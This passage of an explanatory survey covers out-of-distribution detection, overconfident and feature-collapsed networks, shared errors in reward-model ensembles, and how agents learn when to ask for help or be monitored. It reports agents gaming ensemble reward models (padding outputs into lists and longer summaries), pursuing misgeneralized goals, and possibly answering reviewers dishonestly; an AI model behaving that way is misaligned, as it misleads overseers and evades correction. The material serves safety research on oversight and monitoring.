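3. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. From there, each label's score changes at a constant rate, and one label pulls ahead of the others without limit.

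With two labels, the classifier's confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(-g)), where g is the gap between their scores. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 2 per unit of distance, confidence is 88% at distance 1 and 99.995% at distance 5, though the network has no data there. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but dividing them by 10 only moves the 99.995% point to distance 50.

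Unlike confidence, which can't exceed 100%, a learned reward has no upper limit. Suppose a delivery robot trained on paths up to 3 meters wide, and its reward network learned that each extra meter is worth 2 points because the robot can pass people more easily. If the network extends that trend in a straight line, an 8-meter-wide stretch of red ground will score 10 points more than the widest familiar path. An ensemble may not reveal the problem. If five networks learned slopes between 1.8 and 2.2 points per meter, they will add between 9 and 11 points, so all five will score the red ground well above the familiar path, by similar amounts.

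The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident about each one, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. The theorem doesn't cover the transformers behind most language models, because they aren't piecewise linear.

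Some networks do become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. A *radial basis function* network bases its scores on how close an input is to stored examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the labels become about equally probable. The reward predicted by a network of this kind would stop rising, but it could still mislead an agent. If the red ground scored zero by default and the detour scored -4, the robot would cross.

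### Features that training discards

A network converts an image into a list of features before scoring it. Training favors features that help with the task. If texture is enough to distinguish grass, gravel and pavement, training doesn't push the network to keep information about color. Suppose gravel has a roughness of 0.6 and a redness of 0.1, and the red ground has the same roughness but a redness of 0.9. A network that keeps only roughness will represent both as 0.6.

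*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes *feature collapse*, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. Every later calculation then gives the same result for both. This affects distance-based detectors. It also affects ensembles of small scoring networks attached to one language model, like those in *RewardUQ*, because every member uses the same features.

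In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

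Ordinary testing may not expose the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that both reach about 99% accuracy on a simple task, although only one has collapsed features.

Even if the network keeps the useful features, a detector has to give them enough weight. Li and colleagues raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis detectors by more than 10 percentage points by keeping only the most informative combinations of features. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others. For example, a developer who tuned a robot's detector to recognize red ground could make it worse at recognizing ice.

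One remedy is to train the network to preserve distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) - h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, and h gives the network's features for each. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the lower limit prevents collapse, where distant inputs get nearly the same features. For example, if L₁ is 0.1, inputs 5 units apart must have features at least 0.5 apart. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

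*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that earlier methods based on feature distance or density estimated uncertainty less well than ensembles, and suggests feature collapse as a possible reason. Its method encourages the network to preserve distances by using spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. But *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* points out that a tight limit on stretching, by itself, draws features together and makes collapse worse. Preserving distances also preserves differences that don't matter. For example, a network that keeps the color of the ground may also keep every shadow on it, so its detector could raise more false alarms.

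### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

A likelihood model can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than new images of the kind it was trained on, even though it should rate them as less probable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

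The same error occurred in two other types of likelihood model, and stopping the training early didn't prevent it. It also occurred with other pairs of datasets. The effect wasn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. For example, a likelihood model trained on images of grass and gravel, which are full of fine detail, might rate an image of a swept clay court as more probable than either because the court is almost uniform.

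A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this is possible. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The image with the highest probability density is all zeros, but random images from this distribution are almost always about 55 units (√3,072) away from it. A detector that flagged only low densities would rate the all-zero image as the most familiar, even though it would almost never occur.

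A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), instead tests whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so an unusually high value also counts as a warning. This worked in several of the cases where the original method failed. An unfamiliar image can still have a typical likelihood, though, and Li and colleagues warn that different definitions of "typical" can give very different results.

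A likelihood model that fits its training data better isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, and those that fit the faces better weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They argue that a detector needs to compare how probable an image is under the familiar distribution with how probable it is under an unfamiliar one, and a likelihood model estimates only the first.

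### Ensembles that share errors

An ensemble can detect a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring the red ground as harmless. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make the mistake is 1 in 100,000. But if a flaw in their shared data has a 5% chance of misleading all of them, the chance of a unanimous mistake is at least 5%, and adding more members trained on those data won't bring it below that.

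Eisenstein and colleagues tested two ways of making reward-model ensembles more diverse. In a *finetune ensemble*, five models share their initial training on general text and differ only in the random seed for their later training on human preferences. In a *pretrain ensemble*, the initial training also uses different seeds. They had each ensemble choose the best of many candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original language model's output. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the pretrain ensemble's choices won 90% of the time, the finetune ensemble's 87.3% and a single model's 85.3%.

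The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases where further training to raise the reward made the outputs worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that even the pretrain ensembles had missed. They trained language models to earn high rewards from an ensemble and observed how the outputs changed:

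- The share of an assistant's answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers.

Every member of each ensemble favored the change, so disagreement among them gave no warning. The researchers explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but may underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

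Shared initial training is a common cause of shared errors. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle on similar solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), networks that had settled on similar solutions in this way agreed on wrong answers about twice as often as networks trained from different starting points.

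Similar problems affect language models that judge other models' outputs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only 11% as much information as an independent judge would have. In another test, a panel of judges reached the wrong majority verdict on 319 items. Removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected the verdict on 150 of those items.

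Developers can make an ensemble more diverse by separating its members' training earlier. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that members disagree less the more training they share before they separate. This is a disadvantage of building an ensemble by adding several sets of lightweight adjustments to one finished model, although doing so takes much less compute than training several models from scratch.

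### Training on outliers

Another remedy is to train a network to give low confidence on examples that don't belong to any category it was trained on. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give every label the same probability when shown random noise. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to give equal probabilities for the altered image. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

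| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other everyday objects and animals | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Altered noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Both versions made the network much less confident about house numbers, without increasing its error rate on familiar images. But neither helped with objects and animals that resembled the training images. The red ground may be more like these, since a photograph of it has much in common with one of gravel. The stronger version didn't remove the straight-line problem. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by multiplying noise images by a large enough factor, but the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

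*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label to the network. In ReLU networks, this label provably dominates the others as inputs move far from the training data. The proof doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

Developers can also train on real images from outside the familiar categories, a method known as *outlier exposure*. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their tests with new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A robot trained this way might recognize more surfaces as new, but do worse on familiar gravel in poor light.

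The choice of outliers matters too. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which were more like the familiar categories.

### Are detectors measuring the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but methods based on a classifier's features measure whether those features are unusual, and those based on its confidence measure whether it can choose among familiar labels. Both can be wrong even when they work as designed.

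A photograph that contains two familiar objects can make a classifier uncertain about the label, though nothing in it is new. A classifier can also be confident about something unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting more than 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

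The same argument applies to ensembles and other methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. This uncertainty would disappear with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In one experiment, adding training data made such a method worse at detecting new categories.

These methods can still be useful in practice because an imperfect warning can be better than none. *Asymmetric Duos* says that ensembles cope well with distribution shift and that developers have adopted them in safety-critical applications. When Pan and colleagues tested reward models, ensembles and other uncertainty methods were generally better than random choice at selecting reliable predictions, although the results varied between datasets. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection.

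These positions are compatible. A detector that catches half of the dangerous situations is useful if its false alarms are tolerable, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a situation is familiar. Even a perfect detector would flag harmless changes such as repainted walls. Li and colleagues point out that many applications need models to handle changes like these, such as images from a different hospital, not just flag them.

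### Has scale reduced the problem?

Larger models trained on more varied data tend to keep more features, which helps with feature collapse, but progress on difficult cases is slow. Li and colleagues tested models of many sizes on unfamiliar categories that resembled familiar ones. For each model, they trained a classifier on images from both the familiar and unfamiliar categories to estimate the best result any detector could achieve with that model's features. Even for the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, the estimated best AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Actual detectors did worse because they had no unfamiliar examples to learn from.

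Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When one model selected an output, models that shared its initial training overrated it relative to models trained separately. The gap didn't disappear in larger models.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a more encouraging result for language models that predict the next word. They divide a model's avoidable error into a part that an ensemble can remove by combining its members' predictions and a part that remains. Both shrink as models grow, but the first shrinks more slowly. In one family of models, making each member ten times larger reduced the first part by about 31% and the second by about 42%. If the two parts started equal, the ensemble's disagreement would then reflect about 54% of the avoidable error, up from 50%. Disagreement was also higher on specialized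 material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, which suggests that ensembles retain some sensitivity to unusual inputs.

Larger models can still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An ensemble of the best available models might therefore give fewer wrong answers, but its members might also disagree less often when they are wrong, making the remaining errors harder to detect from disagreement.

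## What happens when an agent does not notice that it should ask?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run right" produce the same behavior and the same score. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall. The agent still handles the jumps and monsters well but pursues the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. This is a hard case for any method that has the agent ask when it is unsure, because the agent can be sure of how to run right while pursuing the wrong goal.

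### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could prevent this mistake. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the expert. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each moment, a trigger determined whether it acted alone or used the expert's action. The expert supplied one action at a time, and the first agent didn't learn from it.

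Five of the triggers used the agent's scores for its possible moves. Two made the agent ask when a probability was low, either the highest probability or that of the chosen move. Two others did the same with the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. The fifth made the agent ask when the probabilities were widely spread. Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, the detector that draws a boundary around familiar data. One applied it to the raw game images and the other to the agent's features, the numbers its network extracts from each image. The researchers set every threshold from scores in the ordinary levels and compared the triggers at equal rates of asking. They also included an agent that asked at random.

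Every trigger did better than no help. The five action-based triggers performed about equally well. The detector that used the agent's features clearly beat them, while the one that used raw images barely did. But asking at random also beat all five action-based triggers and roughly matched the detectors.

The timing of the questions helps explain this. The action-based triggers fired mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so the expert could steer the agent earlier. The detector that used the agent's features also fired throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its questions and the appearance of the coin. It may therefore have scored well for the same reason as the random agent.

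A developer who watched only how often the agent asked would also have had no reason to suspect a problem. An action-based threshold that would have triggered questions at 20% of moments in the ordinary levels triggered them at very close to 20% in the new ones. Overall, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

### Why the triggers missed the coin

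To find out how much better a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on the levels with moved coins, with the expert available. Developers can't normally do this because they don't have the new situations in advance. Both triggers did far better than all the others, and the agent using them outscored the expert playing alone.

The two triggers had different inputs, and they learned to ask in different places:

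| What the trigger received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game images | 11.4% of moments | 0% of moments |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% of moments | 13.4% of moments |

The first trigger consistently made the agent ask for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The second made it ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in the second trigger's training levels were on ledges, so the expert's help with those jumps often led the agent to a coin anyway. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a trigger responds to the feature that matters.

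Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The coin's position wasn't useful in training, so training put little pressure on the network to keep it, as with the discarded colors in the previous section. The evidence is indirect, since the features might contain a faint trace of the coin that the second trigger didn't learn to use. Training a small classifier to locate the coin from the features alone would be a more direct test.

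One game and one training method can show that this failure happens, but not how common it is. The expert was also a program that always knew how to play the new levels. The coin occupies only a few pixels, so it is easy to miss, and an agent whose network had already learned from a wide range of images might have kept some information about it.

### Tests beyond CoinRun

Danesh and colleagues also trained some triggers on the test tasks, using different combinations of inputs, in a benchmark of 19 environments. In 15 of them, triggers that received the raw observations did better than those that had only the agent's features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to work alone may not develop features that make its own limits easy to detect. However, the benchmark's CoinRun levels differ in difficulty rather than in where the coin is, so its results are more about missing skill than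 wrong goals.

Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to choose a trigger before deployment, when neither the new tasks nor the expert is available:

1. Developers train a weakened copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest.
2. The copy attempts the full range of training tasks and can hand control to the original agent, which plays the part of the expert.
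3. Developers try many triggers and thresholds on this pair and keep the best.
4. In deployment, the original agent uses that trigger to call the real expert.

The agent scores R for a step it takes alone and R - αR̄ for a step the expert takes, where R is the reward for the action and R̄ is the expert's average reward per action. Developers try several values of α between 0 and 1 to represent different penalties for using the expert. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control scores about zero.

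Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, ahead of fixed rules such as always handing over. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks would have improved the results very little in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception. The procedure requires an estimate of how badly the agent will perform in deployment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the weakened copy similar enough. It may also miss some kinds of failure. A half-trained CoinRun agent fails by running into monsters, and a threshold that catches its uncertainty may not catch a skilled agent that runs confidently past the coin.

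Language-model agents can also fail to notice a gap, or notice one and still handle it badly. In HiL-Bench, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues identify three patterns among coding agents. Some agents hold a confident but wrong belief and detect no gap. Some detect their uncertainty but make the error anyway. Others ask broad, imprecise questions and don't correct themselves. A better detector would help with the first pattern, but in the other two the agent needs to make better use of what it has already detected.

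### When every hypothesis lacks the feature

In CoinRun, the coin was in the image and the network didn't keep it. A robot whose developers listed its features by hand can lack the relevant one from the start. Suppose a delivery robot describes the ground only by its firmness, and gravel and red ground both have a firmness of 1. Its reward function is θ·φ(s), so for every possible set of weights θ,

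θ·φ(red ground) - θ·φ(gravel) = 0

If the robot has learned that gravel is harmless, the red ground will also count as harmless under every remaining hypothesis. Adding more hypotheses of the same kind won't make them differ on this, so the robot will calculate that asking has zero value.

An answer alone wouldn't fix this. Suppose people give 99 gravel crossings a ground score of 0 and one red-ground crossing a score of -50. A robot that averages these scores to fit a single weight for firmness will set that weight to -0.5. Crossing the red ground saves 4 units, so the robot will cross it again despite the score of -50. If it counted the new answer heavily enough to avoid the red ground, it would avoid gravel too. To avoid only the red ground, it needs a new feature that distinguishes the two surfaces.

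### Learning a missing feature from a person

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can add such features. In its example, the agent grows barley and chooses the seeds and fertilizer. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbor explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. Until then, the agent had no concept of the fungus and didn't know it could apply fungicide. It would have been unlikely to discover either from more harvests alone.

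The agent stores its knowledge as a network of variables, with causal links between them and a reward function that depends on some of them. Each observation or piece of advice limits what the true network can be. The agent adds a variable only when the evidence requires one, and otherwise changes as little as possible. It can't check whether earlier crops had the fungus, so its records of those years remain incomplete. In simulations, it learned optimal policies even when it started without variables critical to good decisions.

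These simulations covered only problems with one decision at a time. The expert knew the whole problem and gave sincere, competent and relevant advice. The expert could also speak without being asked, which matters because an agent with no concept of fungus can't ask about it by name.

A physical correction can also reveal a missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes it away. The robot responds as follows:

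1. It estimates how well its known features explain the push.
2. If they explain it well enough, the robot adjusts the weights on those features.
3. If they don't, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature.
4. The person moves the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above the laptop outward.
5. A neural network learns the feature from these movements. The robot then uses the original push to set the feature's weight and plans a new route.

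For step 1, the robot assumes that the probability of a correction is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the corrected path's score under the robot's current reward function. A low β means that the person's behavior has little to do with that score. In an invented example, a delivery robot scores a straight route across red ground at 4 and a detour at 0, and a person pushes it toward the detour. The probability that the person would choose the detour is 1.8% if β = 1 and 40% if β = 0.1. If the two values of β were equally likely before the push, the probability that β = 0.1 is now 96%, which suggests that the robot's reward function lacks a feature. However, a single push could also have been an accident, which would lower the robot's estimate of β in the same way.

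Each teaching movement provides many comparisons because the feature should decrease all the way along it, so each earlier state should have a higher feature value than each later one. An average movement in the experiments had 39 recorded states, which gives 741 ordered pairs. The researchers tested the method on three tasks with a physical robot arm, hiding a different feature each time, such as the distance from a laptop or a person. The learned reward was closer to the true reward than one that a neural network learned entirely from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer, with an average of 61 states.

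Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. But all twelve had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether someone who corrects a robot can work out what it is missing. The robot's measurements also included the positions of the laptop and other objects. If a delivery robot's sensors couldn't record color, people couldn't teach it about redness in this way.

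*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 extension, lets people teach each feature separately before they teach the reward. This removes the need to wait for a correction, but someone still has to think of the feature.

### Learning where the blind spots are

An agent may be able to learn where its mistakes occur without learning which feature is missing. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. If the car can't distinguish an ambulance from other traffic, it will keep driving when it should pull over. The car could still use the size or color of vehicles to predict where it needs help.

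They define a *blind spot* as a state in the agent's description of the world that covers at least one real situation where the agent's action would be unacceptable. One rejection by an overseer therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it isn't. If 5% of the vehicles that look the same to the car are ambulances, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 it encounters will include no ambulance and the overseer will approve its driving every time.

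The method estimates which judgments are misleading, then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody has judged. During use, the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot. The test used a version of the game FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly between pipes. The agent learned to fly high, but flying high near copper pipes loses 100 points, and the agent can't tell what a pipe is made of.

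A simulated overseer provided the training feedback. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to more serious mistakes. The table shows the resulting game scores and how often the agent asked.

| How the agent learned where to ask | Score, strict | Asked, strict | Score, lenient | Asked, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | -319 | 0% | -316 | 0% |
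| Overseer corrects the agent as it plays | -147 | 21% | -125 | 14% |
| Agent compares its choices with demonstrations | -198 | 20% | -186 | 23% |
| Overseer also reviews those differences | -151 | 25% | -373 | 5% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

Corrections reduced the losses by more than half, but the agent still scored far lower than when it always asked. With the lenient overseer, reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help. The demonstrator flew low near copper pipes from the start, and the reviewer accepted the agent's different choices at those early points. Because the demonstrator was careful, the demonstrations never included the dangerous positions that the agent reached later, so the agent had no examples from which to learn to ask there.

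### Random questions and separate monitors

Developers can also add safeguards that work even when the agent has no doubt, such as having it ask questions at random moments. The CoinRun results are the clearest evidence for random questions, and Danesh and colleagues found them competitive in several other environments. Random questions work best when a mistake takes many steps. If an expert could redirect the agent at any of 20 moments, and the agent has a 10% chance of asking at each one, there is an 88% chance that it asks at least once in time. If one decision causes the damage, as when a robot drives onto a clay court, the chance is only 10%.

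A random question should include the raw camera image and allow any reply. The expert in CoinRun had access to the game and could choose any action, but a person who receives only a list of options written by the agent may not find the right one. A message that labels the red ground as gravel would also hide the problem from that person.

A separate monitor with its own features can detect something that the agent's network has discarded. The best evidence is that triggers using raw observations did well in CoinRun and in most of Danesh and colleagues' environments, but those triggers were trained on the test tasks. The raw-image detector in CoinRun, which had no such training, did little better than the action-based triggers. It could detect the coin from the image, but it also had to give the coin more weight than a change in the background.

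Human judgments can show a monitor which differences matter. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' classifier used only the agent's own features, yet it prevented many mistakes because it was trained on simulated human feedback about where they occurred. Combining such feedback with separate features should work better, though neither their experiments nor the CoinRun tests tried this. A monitor trained with the same data and objective as the agent may discard the same information.

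### Interruption and later review

People can interrupt an agent whether or not it asks, as users of Claude Code do. Bobu and colleagues' method also begins when a person interrupts the agent. In FlappyBird, corrections were the most useful practical form of feedback.

The overseer in FlappyBird was a program that watched every step and could correctly predict each action's outcome, so the agent's software could treat the overseer's silence as approval. A human supervisor who watches a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of seeing at least one of ten identical mistakes, but may miss several first. By then a delivery robot could have damaged several courts, and its software would have recorded the missed mistakes as acceptable. Interruption is a better safeguard when the agent moves slowly enough for someone to react and when silence doesn't count as approval.

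Review happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first mistake, but it can cover decisions on which the agent never asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for choosing those decisions at random. They also tested their method on Catcher, a game where some falling fruit is dangerous and the agent can't tell which. They scored each blind-spot classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as HiL-Bench's Ask-F1. With a lenient overseer, the scores on states outside the feedback were:

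| Source of the feedback | F1 |
|---|---|
| Judgments of the agent's actions in random states | 0.70 |
| Corrections during play | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations with reviewed differences | 0.15 |

The researchers consider it unrealistic for a person to give feedback on randomly chosen states. Judging recordings would be easier, but recordings contain only the states the agent reached, so the results might be worse than in this test.

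Reviewers can also check random decisions to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes without asking. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But this doesn't rule out rare, severe mistakes. If the robot meets red ground in one decision out of 10,000, there is a 97% chance that the 300 decisions won't include any. Reviewers therefore need to add cases from complaints, from a separate monitor, and from places where other robots asked for help.

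A reviewer who tries to save time by asking the agent whether it noticed anything unusual may not get an honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true. Even an honest agent would have left the coin out of its account of the CoinRun level if its network had no representation of the coin.
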